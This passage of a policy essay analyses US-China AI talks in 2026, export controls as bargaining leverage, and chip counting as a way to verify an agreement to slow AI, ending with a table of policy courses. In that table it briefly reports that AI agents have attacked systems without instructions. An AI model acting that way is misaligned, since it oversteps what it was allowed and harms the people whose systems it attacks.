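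The talks moved faster in 2026 despite the chip dispute. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

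The November rule on remote access came three days before Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, and Xi still called for cooperation on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

New chip controls therefore haven't stopped the two governments from talking. Beijing suspended nuclear arms-control consultations in July 2024 to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan, but it has not broken off talks in response to chip controls. However, none of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI or lets inspectors into a data centre. Beijing may be willing to discuss hotlines with a government it distrusts but unwilling to accept anything more demanding.

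How much trust matters also depends on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values both sides slowing down at 3, both sides racing at 1 and slowing down alone at 0. If it values racing alone at 4, it does better by racing whatever the other side does, so trust alone won't change its mind. But it might value racing alone at only 2 if it thinks the winner could lose control of its own AI. If p is the probability that the other side slows down, slowing down is then worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Slowing down is better whenever p is above one half, so making the other side's promise more believable could change the government's decision.

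Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said that it must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules on AI and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi gives up little by calling for coordination, and such calls may suit the country that is behind. Still, Washington's lack of interest in binding rules may have limited the talks at least as much as China's resentment of the controls.

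### Trading controls for an agreement

Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the US use trade restrictions as leverage. They argue that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the US should offer limits that bind both countries, and should threaten to restrict trade if China refuses. The US could also offer to loosen existing controls in return for agreement. Either way, the plan works only if China badly wants what the US can withhold and believes the US will keep its word.

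Chatham House doubts that chips are valuable enough to bargain with, since smuggling and better algorithms reduce China's need for legal imports. It also criticises Washington's frequent changes of policy, which have left even American allies unsure what to plan for. A Chinese negotiator would similarly have little reason to rely on a promise of chips, since the next administration, or Congress, might withdraw it.

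Beijing's response to the H200 supports Chatham House's argument. Bessent himself remarked on "a paucity of orders" from China. Chinese labs want chips badly enough to pay smugglers up to twice the normal price, but Washington would be negotiating with the government, which has other priorities. Advanced chipmaking machines would probably tempt Beijing more, because they would help it become self-reliant. They would also be the most dangerous thing to trade away, since China would keep them if the agreement collapsed. Rented compute is safer to offer because Washington can cut it off.

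The Trump administration has loosened export controls in exchange for rare earths, but it does not appear to have loosened chip controls in return for any of the AI agreements of 2026. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy.

Using export controls as leverage conflicts with using them to preserve a lead, because leverage requires Washington to be willing to lift some of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says the United States should seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Under his plan, China would gain a safer world but stay behind, an offer Goldstein and Salib expect it to reject. Anthropic adds to the difficulty by arguing that democracies should lead in AI so they can shape its rules.

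Lifland would first pause American AI development to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it safely could and try to slow China down. A pause would be a more convincing signal than a speech because it requires a sacrifice, but the United States would lose part of a short lead before China had agreed to anything. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

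### Counting the chips

Any agreement to slow AI development has to deal with cheating. Because frontier training needs so many AI chips, inspectors who know where the chips are can limit what a country trains without reading its code. This is easiest while a few companies make nearly all the chips. A separate Chinese supply makes it harder, because foreigners can't check how many chips leave Chinese factories. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys proposed ways of checking, both unilateral and joint, for general readers.

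The controls have made chips harder to count in one respect, because they pushed part of the trade underground. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled compute differ by about 1.3 million H100e, enough to fill 13 clusters as large as the biggest American ones in Harithas's comparison. Harithas, writing for CSIS, argues that China needs one sufficiently large cluster, not parity in total chips. If he is right, this uncertainty is a serious problem, because inspectors could have a good estimate of the national total and still miss that cluster.

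Chips sold legally with location tracking would be much easier to count. The need for verification is therefore a better argument for selling tracked chips than for withholding them, as long as China accepts the tracking. China's complaint about supposed backdoors in the H20 suggests it might not, at least outside a wider agreement.

This approach is getting harder as China makes more of its own chips. Kyle Chan told a House committee that China is trying to localise nearly every major segment of its chip supply chain. If Huawei makes chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s in 2026, as Epoch AI estimates, hiding a tenth of them would be enough for a cluster equivalent to 88,000 H100s. At the efficiency of Huawei's CloudMatrix system, that cluster would draw about 160 megawatts, compared with 70 for one built from Nvidia's GB200 systems. Satellites and power records could help find a site that large,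 but they couldn't show what it was training.

Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies would reveal more than counting chips. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, but it is much harder to imagine China letting foreigners into its labs, or the United States letting Chinese inspectors into Anthropic. The agreement on human involvement in military decisions has no known means of verification, since a count of chips can't show whether an officer approved a strike.

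### What would favour each course

| Course | What would have to be true | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten controls and slow down at home | A year or so of extra safety work is enough, and controls can create a lead that long | The lead has averaged seven months, and one lab has delayed training by weeks |
| Trade controls for a joint slowdown | Safety work needs years, Beijing wants American technology, and each side can catch cheating | Beijing kept most H200s out, and nobody can count China's chips accurately |
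| Loosen controls to build trust | Both governments fear losing control of AI, and the controls are the main obstacle to a deal | Talks continued after new controls, and Trump opposes global rules |
| Sell chips and compete commercially | AI advances gradually, and dependence gives Washington lasting influence | AI is speeding up, and Beijing is refusing to stay dependent |
| Tighten controls and race | The danger of losing control is small, and a short lead brings lasting power | AI agents have already attacked systems without instructions, and no model has built its successor unaided |

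The choice between racing and cooperating depends largely on how long safety work will take, which nobody knows. If a few months would make a real difference, the United States could use its present lead for that work without China's consent, and stricter controls would give it a little more time. If safety work takes many years, the controls matter mainly because they affect the chances of an agreement.

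Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. An American offer to relax a chip control in return for inspections of large data centres would be the first direct test of whether the United States can use the controls to bargain for safety. If Beijing instead refused to continue the AI dialogue because of the November rule, that would be the clearest sign yet that new controls can damage cooperation.
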